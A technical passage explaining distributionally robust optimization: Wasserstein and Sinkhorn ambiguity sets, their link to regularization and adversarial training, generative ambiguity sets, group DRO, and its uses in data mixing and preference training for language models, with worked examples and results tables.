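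Suppose the training data contain two patients, aged 50 and 70, each with probability ½, and patients at the new hospital are equally likely to be 60 or 90. Moving the 50-year-old to 60 and the 70-year-old to 90 changes age by an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15 years. The opposite pairing gives an average of ½ × 40 + ½ × 10 = 25 years. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller average, 15 years. The KL divergence of the new hospital's distribution from the training distribution is infinite, because the training data give both new ages zero probability.

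In general, the type-$p$ Wasserstein distance is

$$W_p(Q, P) = \Big( \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[\|z - z'\|^p\big] \Big)^{1/p}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are cases (input and label together) and the plan $\pi$ is a joint distribution that has $Q$ and $P$ as its two marginals. The example used $p = 1$.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) defines the ambiguity set as every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $r$ of the training data. With $p = 1$ and a radius of one year, the set includes distributions in which every patient is a year older, 10% of patients are 10 years older, or 1% are 100 years older.

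Real records have many features, so the user must also decide how many years of age count as much as one unit of lactic acid. The 2019 tutorial also assigns a distance $\kappa$ to switching a label between sick and healthy, and an infinite $\kappa$ rules out any switch.

### An adversary who pays for every move

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but duality again reduces the search to a single number. For $p = 1$,

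$$\max_{W_1(Q,\hat P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{z}\big[\ell(z) - \lambda \|z - z_i\|\big] \right\}$$

where $\hat P$ is the distribution of the training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$. (For other values of $p$, both $r$ and the distance appear to the power $p$.)

Suppose an adversary moves training points to raise the model's loss, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of distance a point moves. For each point, the adversary picks the destination with the highest penalized loss, meaning the loss there minus the penalty for the move. The expected loss under any plan is the average penalized loss plus the average penalty, and the average penalty is at most $\lambda r$ if the plan stays within the radius $r$. Every $\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. Kuhn and colleagues show that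 the smallest of these bounds equals the worst case.

For example, suppose every training patient is 70, nobody can be older than 90, and the radius is one year. The loss is zero up to age 80 and rises by 0.1 for each further year, so it is 1 at age 90. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per year moved, the adversary's net gain from moving a patient to 90 is $1 - 20\lambda$. The penalty that gives the tightest bound is $\lambda = 0.05$, where this gain reaches zero, and the worst-case loss is 0.05. In the worst distribution, 5% of the patients are 90 and the others are 70.

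Without an age limit, any penalty below 0.1 per year of age moved lets the loss minus the penalty grow indefinitely, so the best penalty is 0.1 and the worst-case loss is 0.1. No distribution reaches this loss, but some come close. Moving 1% of patients to age 170 gives a loss of 0.09, and moving 0.1% to age 1,070 gives 0.099.

### The same thing as regularization

For linear models, training against this adversary reduces to a familiar method. Suppose the model gives a patient the score $w \cdot x$, labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is $L(y\,w\cdot x)$, where $L$ is the logistic loss or the hinge loss (the loss used in support vector machines). The slope of either loss is at most 1 in magnitude. Assume also that labels cannot switch and that inputs can take any real value.

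Moving an input by $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. This is at most $\|w\|_* \|\delta\|$, where the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $w \cdot \delta$ over all moves of length 1. The loss therefore rises by at most $\|w\|_*$ per unit of distance. The average distance is at most $r$, so the expected loss rises by at most $r\|w\|_*$.

The adversary can get as close to this limit as desired by moving a tiny fraction of patients very far in the direction that hurts most, because both losses have a slope at or near 1 for badly misclassified cases. So

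$$\max_{W_1(Q,\hat P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(y_i\, w \cdot x_i) + r\,\|w\|_*$$

This is ordinary training with regularization, a penalty on large weights that is a standard defence against overfitting. For other convex losses with a bounded slope, the penalty is multiplied by the loss's steepest slope.

The choice of distance determines the penalty. Suppose model C puts a weight of 3 on one test result and ignores another, model D puts 1.5 on each, and their training losses are 0.30 and 0.34. With Euclidean distance, the penalty is based on the Euclidean norm of the weights, which is 3 for C and about 2.12 for D, so model D is the better choice once the radius exceeds about 0.045. If we instead measure a move by the largest change in any single feature, the penalty is based on the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso (a regression method that sets many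 weights to zero). That sum is 3 for both models, so model C is better at every radius because its training loss is lower.

A developer who penalizes large weights is thus already doing a form of Wasserstein DRO. This helps explain why such penalties work, but it also gives less reason to expect gains from Wasserstein DRO, since relabelling the penalty as robustness doesn't change the model. Chen and Paschalidis describe a similar, older result in which guarding a linear regression against bounded errors in each feature also adds a lasso penalty.

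Holding the labels constant still allows the relation between input and label to change. A patient labeled "healthy" keeps that label even when their test results move from healthy to alarming values, so the ball contains some Y|X shifts as well as covariate shifts.

The equivalence depends on its conditions. If ages have an upper limit, the adversary can't move anyone arbitrarily far, and $r\|w\|_*$ is only an upper bound on the increase. With squared error, the loss gets steeper without limit. Moving a fraction $1/m$ of patients a distance $mr$ then adds roughly $m r^2$ to the expected loss, which grows without bound as $m$ increases. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) therefore matches the type of distance to the growth of the loss. For squared error the match is $p = 2$, and the worst case becomes

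$$\left(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}} + r\|w\|_*\right)^2$$

### Adversarial training

As $p$ goes to infinity, the limit on the average move becomes a limit on every move. With fixed labels, the worst case is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le r} \; \ell(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Adversarial training minimizes this quantity, usually to protect image classifiers from tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes. The adversary can't exceed the radius for one patient by changing others less. In the age example, a radius of one year now means the adversary can't make any patient older than 71, so the worst-case loss is zero.

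Finding the worst-case move of a data point is hard when the model is a neural network, because the loss can have many peaks and gradient steps may stop at a low one. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) lists the cases in which efficient algorithms exist for a Wasserstein ball. One case is a smooth loss with a penalty for moving that grows fast enough (as squared distance does) and has a large weight $\lambda$. The loss minus the weighted penalty, which the adversary maximizes, then has a single peak. But a large $\lambda$ corresponds to a small radius, so this guarantee covers only small shifts.

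### Unrealistic worst cases

A model trained to guard against impossible patients, such as 170-year-olds, may be less accurate on real ones. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) warns that Wasserstein sets may contain highly irrelevant distributions, and replaces the single limit on moving cost with several separate ones.

*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) gives an example from electricity planning, with a Wasserstein radius of 0.15 and an average demand of 1.5. When demand has three possible levels with probabilities 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, the worst-case distribution moves most of the middle level's probability to the top level. When there is also a rare extreme level, its probability rises to 8.5% in the worst case, apparently from about 1%, judging by the mean and the radius. Wasserstein distance measures how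 far probability moves, but doesn't limit how many times more likely an event becomes. The paper proposes adding a KL term to limit that increase.

The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues counts the same property as an advantage, because it lets the set include disasters absent from the data. Which view is right depends on whether the extreme case could happen, which can't be determined from distance alone.

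Wang and colleagues raise a different objection. If a worst distribution exists for $n$ training examples, there is always one that consists of at most $n + 1$ points, even when the real quantity, such as blood pressure, varies continuously. They therefore use the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the cost of a plan:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(z_i, z)\big] + \tau\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \hat P \otimes \nu\big) \Big\}$$

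Here $c$ is the cost of moving a training example $z_i$ to $z$, $\nu$ is a reference distribution that the user chooses, $\hat P \otimes \nu$ pairs training examples with independent draws from $\nu$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the term. If $\nu$ is continuous, sending a training patient to a single point has infinite cost, so every plan must spread each patient over a region. The dual becomes

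$$\min_{\lambda > 0} \left\{ \lambda r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell(z) - \lambda c(z_i,z)}{\lambda\tau}\right)\right] \right\}$$

A smoothed maximum replaces the adversary's highest profit, using the same logarithm of an average exponential as in the KL ball. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the smoothed maximum approaches the ordinary maximum and the method approaches Wasserstein DRO.

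Smoothing also makes training easier, because a program can estimate an average by sampling, while finding the best destination takes a global search. Wang and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $1/\delta^2$ to get within $\delta$ of the optimum, nearly the same number as ERM. They report that it consistently outperformed ERM, Wasserstein DRO and KL DRO on new data in stock ordering, portfolio selection and adversarial classification.

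A continuous worst case can still be implausible. For example, the region around a patient's record may include combinations of test results that no living person has, unless $\nu$ excludes them.

### Ambiguity sets made by a generator

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, so it might provide the missing information about which data are plausible. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) builds an ambiguity set from diffusion models, which generate data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) introduces a method called GAS-DRO, which extends the idea to variational autoencoders (VAEs). These models compress each example into a short code and reconstruct the example from that code.

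Let $P_\phi$ be the distribution that a generator with parameters $\phi$ produces, and let $J(\phi)$ be its reconstruction loss, which measures how badly it recovers the source data. The training problem is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\phi:\, J(\phi) \le b} \; \mathbb{E}_{P_\phi}\big[\ell(\theta; X, Y)\big]$$

where the budget $b$ plays the role of the radius. Wen and Yang prove that $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\phi)$ is at most $J(\phi)$ plus terms that do not depend on $\phi$.

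Whether a KL ball can include new cases depends on the order of the two distributions. An ordinary KL ball limits $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, which excludes new cases. The reversed divergence, $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, allows new cases in $Q$ but is infinite if $Q$ leaves out cases that occur under $P$.

This bound does little to keep the new cases realistic. If $Q$ is 90% source data and 10% arbitrary data, $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is at most $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. Whether the added cases look like real patients depends on what the generator tends to produce.

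GAS-DRO works as follows:

1. Train the generator on the source data.
2. Adjust the generator to increase the predictor's loss on generated examples minus $\mu$ times the reconstruction loss. Raise $\mu$ when the reconstruction loss exceeds the budget, and lower it otherwise.
3. Draw a data set from the adjusted generator and train the predictor on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Wen and Yang can't simply differentiate through the random sampling in step 2, so they use proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-loss samples more likely while limiting the size of each change. They prove that training converges to an approximately stationary point, which may not be the best solution. The proof assumes that step 2 finds the exact maximum for each value of $\mu$, which gradient training of a neural network doesn't guarantee. *3D-Learning* (2026) applies the diffusion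 set to models judged by the decisions their predictions lead to.

### Tests of the generative method

Wen and Yang tested GAS-DRO on two tasks. In the first, a network predicted the carbon intensity of electricity, which is the emissions per kilowatt-hour. It trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, and the 14 test sets came from earlier years in California and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom.

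In the second, a very small network learned to classify handwritten digits from 4,096 images in MNIST, a standard collection. The eight test sets came from MNIST and from USPS, a US Postal Service collection, with and without added corruption. The table also includes DRAGEN, an earlier method that puts a Wasserstein ball around the compressed codes of a VAE.

| Method | Forecast error, average | Forecast error, worst set | Digit accuracy, average | Digit accuracy, worst set |
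|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 62.03% | 42.38% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 67.05% | 46.11% |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 65.28% | 45.38% |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 68.25% | 46.84% |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 71.52% | 50.58% |

GAS-DRO's average forecast error was less than half that of Wasserstein DRO. It was also nearly as accurate as ERM on familiar data, with 85.31% accuracy on uncorrupted MNIST digits compared with 85.63% for ERM. The 2025 paper reports the same forecasting figures, so the two papers provide only one forecasting result.

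Much of GAS-DRO's improvement over ERM came from the generated data rather than from the search for a worst case. When Wen and Yang trained the forecaster in the ordinary way on data augmented by a diffusion model, its average error was 0.0271. This was lower than the error with either KL or Wasserstein DRO, and the reduction from ERM was more than 60% of the reduction GAS-DRO achieved.

The tested version of Wasserstein DRO replaces the exact worst case with an adversarial approximation, so its poor forecasts may reflect the approximation as much as the Wasserstein ball. Still, KL DRO forecast better without adding any new cases, so admitting unseen data is not enough to make a method more robust.

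The kind of change also matters. When Wen and Yang added independent random noise to the forecasting data, Wasserstein DRO's average error was 20% below ERM's. With smooth, patterned noise, it was less than 10% below ERM's, while GAS-DRO's error was 76% below. Wen and Yang suggest that a Wasserstein ball captures small, smooth perturbations better than patterns that extend over a long stretch of the data.

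GAS-DRO takes much more time and memory to train than ERM. With a diffusion model, training the forecaster took 1,897 seconds and about 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 143 seconds and 33 megabytes for ERM. Using a VAE instead cut the time to 494 seconds with almost the same average error (0.0168). Wasserstein DRO took longer than either, at 2,896 seconds. Once trained, all the forecasters run equally fast because they share the same network design.

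The developer also has to set the method's budget. A budget of about 0.015 gave the lowest average error across the forecasting data sets. Smaller budgets kept the generator too close to the training data, and larger ones made the forecaster guard against irrelevant distributions. A developer who has no data from other regions or years can't find the best value this way.

The generator must be able to produce distributions close to those the predictor will be used on. Wen and Yang call a generator $\Gamma$-expressive if, for every possible deployment distribution, some setting of its parameters produces a distribution within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of it. The search for the worst case can then fall short by up to an extra $L_x\Gamma$, where $L_x$ is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data. Halving the width of the diffusion network raised the worst forecast error from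 0.0509 to 0.0608, which is consistent with this analysis.

The guarantee also requires a budget large enough to include the parameters that approximate the worst deployment distribution. To represent a hospital full of 90-year-olds, a generator trained on younger patients would have to extrapolate correctly to their ages, and the developer can't check that without records of patients that old.

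## What changes when the ambiguity set is built from groups?

Developers often know which kinds of patients could become more or less common, even if they can't say what a new hospital's records will look like. They can then build the ambiguity set from those groups instead of using a ball around the training data. Hu and colleagues did this with categories whose proportions could shift by a limited amount, while group DRO lets the proportions shift by any amount.

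Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from $m$ known groups. If $P_g$ is the distribution of cases in group $g$, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group:

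$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \max_{g} \, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]$$

Group DRO therefore minimizes the worst-group loss. In the running example it selects model B (0.5 versus 1.0 for model A), regardless of the minority's share of the training data. CVaR switched to model A when the figures were error rates, but group DRO still selects B because all patients in a group share one weight.

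Group DRO has no radius to set, but it requires a group label for every patient in the training records, though the finished model doesn't need labels for new patients. The method also assumes that each group has the same distribution at every hospital. If the minority patients at a new hospital differ from those in the records, their distribution lies outside the ambiguity set.

The groups need not be demographic. Sagawa and colleagues used them against spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold for most training examples but not in general. For example, photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so a classifier can score well by relying on the background. If each combination of bird type and background is its own group, a classifier that relies on the background has a high loss on the group of waterbirds on land.

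### How the weights move

The training algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size. Then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's weight.

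Suppose the weights start at 90% and 10%, the step size is 1, and each group's weight is updated once for model A. The majority's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.1}$ and the minority's by $e^{1.0}$. After rescaling, the minority has about 21% of the weight, which is above the one-sixth threshold where model B becomes the better choice.

An earlier algorithm put the weight on whichever group had the highest loss at that moment, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, the gap between their own algorithm's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Its training time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

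A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance, for example by sampling every group equally often. When the losses are convex, some fixed set of weights gives the Group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Such weights may not exist when the losses aren't convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

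### Waterbirds and CelebA

The experiments that made Group DRO well known used ResNet50, a standard image classifier of the time. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds data set by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. The task in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, was to tell blond hair from dark. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 showed blond men. The table gives accuracy on test images.

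| | Average, ERM | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard training | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
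| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard training, the networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group. A model with almost no training loss is close to optimal for both ERM and Group DRO, so Group DRO has almost no training loss left to reduce. The poor test results came from a failure to generalize, since a large network can fit the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to classify new ones.

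Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by raising the penalty on large weights to 1,000 or 10,000 times its usual value or by ending training early. The models then had to misclassify some training examples, and the choice of objective determined which groups had the most errors. Under the strong penalty, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst Waterbirds group even in training, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO.

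The benefit looks larger in the table than it is, because the penalty and early stopping made ERM much worse on the smallest groups. In a fairer comparison, where Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal sampling of the groups, and 91.4% for Group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Most of the gain on images came from balancing the groups, and adapting the weights added three to six points. Adapting them mattered more on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. Equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM there (64.8% versus 66.4%), while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

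The tuned version of Group DRO includes a correction for small groups, which models overfit more easily. It adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ training examples, where the user tunes the constant $C$. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Why reweighting can end at the same model as ERM

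In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain why methods that train on a weighted average of the examples' losses do not improve on standard training. Their explanation covers every such method, including Group DRO and the f-divergence methods, even if the weights change at each step.

A linear model with three features and two training patients shows the idea. Let the first patient have features $(1, 0, 1)$ and label 3, and the second have features $(0, 1, 1)$ and label 0. The parameters $(3, 0, 0)$ fit both patients perfectly, and so do $(2, -1, 1)$. With squared error, each gradient step adds some multiple of the first patient's features and some multiple of the second's to the parameters. Reweighting changes the multiples and nothing else. If training starts from zero, the parameters always have the form

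$$a\,(1, 0, 1) + b\,(0, 1, 1)$$

and only $a = 2$, $b = -1$ fits both labels. Every weighting that reaches zero training error therefore ends at $(2, -1, 1)$, as ERM does. The other solution, $(3, 0, 0)$, might work better on new patients, but no choice of weights leads there.

Zhai and colleagues prove this for linear models whose training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. They extend it to very wide neural networks trained with squared error, whose predictions on new cases approach those of ERM as the width grows. For linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, the parameters keep growing, but their direction converges to that of the classifier that separates the two labels by the widest margin, regardless of the weights. In a demonstration with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO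 all converged to the same linear model.

A mild penalty on large weights doesn't help. For wide networks trained with squared error, if the penalized model still gets its training error below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that Group DRO helps only when the penalty is strong enough to worsen the training fit.

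The argument no longer applies if training stops early, because the weights affect the path to the final model. It also fails for classification losses that fall off more slowly than the logistic loss, because the final direction of a linear classifier then depends on the weights. The theorems are about linear models and infinitely wide networks, so they only approximate real networks. In practice, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% with no extra regularization, although Sagawa and colleagues describe their unregularized results as showing no improvement. The weights also matter throughout training when a model can't fit its training data perfectly, because it has to trade some examples off against others.

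### Groups that nobody has labelled

Many data sets contain no group labels, sometimes because privacy rules forbid collecting them. CVaR handles this by guarding every subpopulation above a minimum size, but it can fill the worst case with unlucky individuals. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, remove this weakness by letting only the distribution of the features change. Their ambiguity set contains every subpopulation, defined by its features $X$, that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the source. The worst-case loss becomes

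$$\min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X] - \eta\big)_+\Big] \right\}$$

This is the CVaR formula with each patient's loss replaced by the expected loss of patients with the same features.

The replacement restores the ranking of the two models by error rate. Suppose the features reveal which group a patient belongs to, and all patients in a group have the same chance of a wrong prediction. The worst 20% of patients then have an average error of 55% under model A and 35% under model B, whereas ordinary CVaR gave 95% for A and 100% for B.

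Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression in which 15% of the points lie left of zero and follow a different slope from the rest. The labels of the majority are noisy. ERM fits the majority and leaves the minority with a high loss, while CVaR puts its weight on the noisiest points of the majority. Only the new method fits a line that works reasonably well for both groups.

The expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X]$ is unknown. If several annotators can label the same case, averaging their labels gives an estimate, but a patient has only one outcome. Duchi and colleagues instead assume that the expected loss varies smoothly with the features, so the worst case can't include one unlucky patient without including similar patients. Their guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. In one version, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ with $n$ examples and $d$ features,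 so halving the error with nine features takes about 1,000 times as much data. They report much better behaviour in practice, including when predicting recidivism and judging whether texts have similar meanings.

The method also assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in every subpopulation. That is doubtful for recidivism, where unrecorded factors such as income may differ between groups. Duchi and colleagues offer an extension that bounds the loss when such factors exist, but the bound gets looser as the factors' influence grows.

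### Groups whose own distributions are uncertain

Developers may know the groups but have too few records to know what each one looks like, or expect the groups themselves to change. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, put a separate Wasserstein ball around each group and allow every mixture of the distributions in those balls:

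$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g \max_{W_1(Q_g, \hat P_g) \le r_g} \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}[\ell]$$

Here $\hat P_g$ is the distribution of the training examples in group $g$, and $r_g$ is the group's radius. Each round of training first moves every example to increase its loss, with a penalty for the distance moved, then raises the weights of the groups with high losses and updates the model. Because the examples move, the theorems of Zhai and colleagues don't cover this method.

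Konti and colleagues tested it on US census records of 47,621 people, predicting whether each person earns more than $50,000. They formed six groups by crossing three racial categories with the income label. The two smallest groups each contained about 1% of the people. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the natural proportions.

| | Accuracy, average of the six groups | Accuracy, worst group |
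|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Wasserstein DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Wasserstein ball around each group | 71.5% | 61.3% |

The average counts all six groups equally, however small they are. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would score 50% on this average and 0% on the worst group. The first two methods come close to those scores. Most of the improvement comes from using groups at all. The extra five points from the separate balls are about as large as the variation between the ten training runs.

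The balls seem to matter more under larger shifts. When Konti and colleagues varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was around 40% to 45%, and their method's was 60% to 63%. But they reported each method at its best-performing penalty, which favours methods that have a penalty to tune. In the main test the best penalty was only 0.0001, so the number and size of the gradient steps probably limited how far the examples moved more than the penalty did. It is therefore hard to say which ambiguity set the model was trained against.

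### Setting the mix of pretraining data

Language models never fit their training text perfectly, so the weights can make a lasting difference. Their developers also have ready-made groups in the sources of the text, such as web pages, books and code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used Group DRO to decide how much of each source to include when pretraining a model, the stage at which it learns to predict text. They

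1. trained a small reference model on the default mix;
2. trained a second small model with Group DRO, using its loss minus the reference model's loss in each source;
3. averaged the group weights over that training run, and trained a large model in the ordinary way on data sampled in those proportions.

The subtraction in the second step keeps DoReMi from giving more weight to text that no model can predict well. Suppose the second model has a loss of 3.0 on chat logs and 1.5 on encyclopedia articles, and the reference model has losses of 2.9 and 1.0. Plain Group DRO would raise the weight of the chat logs, where little improvement is possible. DoReMi raises the weight of the articles instead, because the gap between the two models is 0.5 on the articles and only 0.1 on the chat logs.

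On The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, DoReMi used two models with 280 million parameters to choose the training mix for a model with 8 billion. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, and the share of scientific preprints fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model predicted text from every source better than one trained on the default mix, including the sources whose share DoReMi had reduced. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very unpredictable sources need few examples, and that skills learned from the other sources also help with these. Average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the model reached the default-mix model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. Finding the mix took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model.

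The mix was less stable than these results suggest. With small models of 1 billion parameters, DoReMi favoured a different collection of web text. *Chameleon* (2025) criticizes DoReMi's dependence on the quality of the reference model, and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the weights can swing widely during training. In tests for *Aioli* (2024), each existing mixing method did worse than equal sampling on at least one data set.

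Popular methods have since moved away from optimizing for the worst case. *LinMix* (2026) describes how developers now train many small models on random mixes and fit a regression that predicts performance from the mix. They optimize the mix for a chosen measure of performance, so the result depends on how well that measure represents later uses. DoReMi's last step may also lose something, because it discards the reweighted model and keeps only the proportions. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) proves, for linear regression with two sources, that adjusting the learning rate separately for each source can achieve pairs of losses that changing the mix cannot.

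### Reasoning and preferences

After pretraining, developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers and reward correct solutions. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group the problems by how often the model currently solves them in eight attempts, and regroup them as it improves. Groups with high losses get exponentially larger weights, which amounts to minimizing a smoothed version of the worst-group loss:

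$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log \sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b}$$

Here $L_b$ is the loss of group $b$, and the expression exceeds the worst-group loss by at most $(\log B)/\eta$.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, this raised the worst group's accuracy on a single attempt from 33.9% to 39.6%. In larger tests, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for one with 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for one with 8 billion. A variant that left the weights unchanged and gave harder groups more attempts during training did about as well. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training less on problems the model already solves, which is a gain in efficiency more than protection against a new deployment distribution.

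Preference training is closer to the original purpose of Group DRO. People compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If groups of people disagree, averaging their judgements favours the majority, a problem that *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces to the training objective itself. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average with the worst group:

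$$\min_{\pi} \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim P_g}\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In this objective, $y_w$ is the response people preferred to $y_l$ for the prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Without the maximum over groups, the objective is the one used in direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method. The prompt includes the group's identity, so the model can answer different groups differently. Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-off groups on global survey data, and warn that the objective may lower average performance.

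A larger weight doesn't supply missing data, however. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that trains for the group with the lowest reward. In a test where the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones, the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before its results came near the majority's. *SharedRep-RLHF* proposes using everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own data only to learn how that group differs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested one small model on multiple-choice survey questions and found that results were most even when each group's weight was based on how well the model had served it so far.

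Results in *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) cast doubt on how much the worst-group objective contributes by itself. Their method combines three protections: worst-case group weights, small adversarial changes to the numerical representation of the prompt, and an allowance for some preference labels to flip. They sorted the data into six groups by automatic clustering and changed the groups' proportions at test time, which is the shift that Group DRO is designed for. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% for DPO and 76.8% with the group weights alone. The adversarial changes alone gave 80.4%, and all three protections together gave 81.7%. On a second model, with 1 billion parameters, DPO and the group weights alone both scored 83.4%. The clusters may not correspond to people with different preferences, so the result is weaker evidence about groups that really disagree.

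## How large should the ambiguity set be?

Most ambiguity sets have a radius, although group DRO's does not, and the choice of radius can determine which model a hospital gets. In the running example, a developer who allows for minority shares up to 15% keeps model A, but one who allows for shares up to 20% switches to model B. If the share stays at 10%, model B's average loss is 0.04 higher than model A's.

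Whether B's higher loss without a shift is worth accepting depends on how likely a shift is and how large it would be. At a share of 20%, B's advantage is 0.02, so B has the lower expected loss only if a shift to 20% is more than twice as likely as no shift. At a share of 50%, the advantage is 0.20, and a chance above one in six is enough. DRO is meant for developers who can't state these probabilities, and it uses the size of the ambiguity set in their place.

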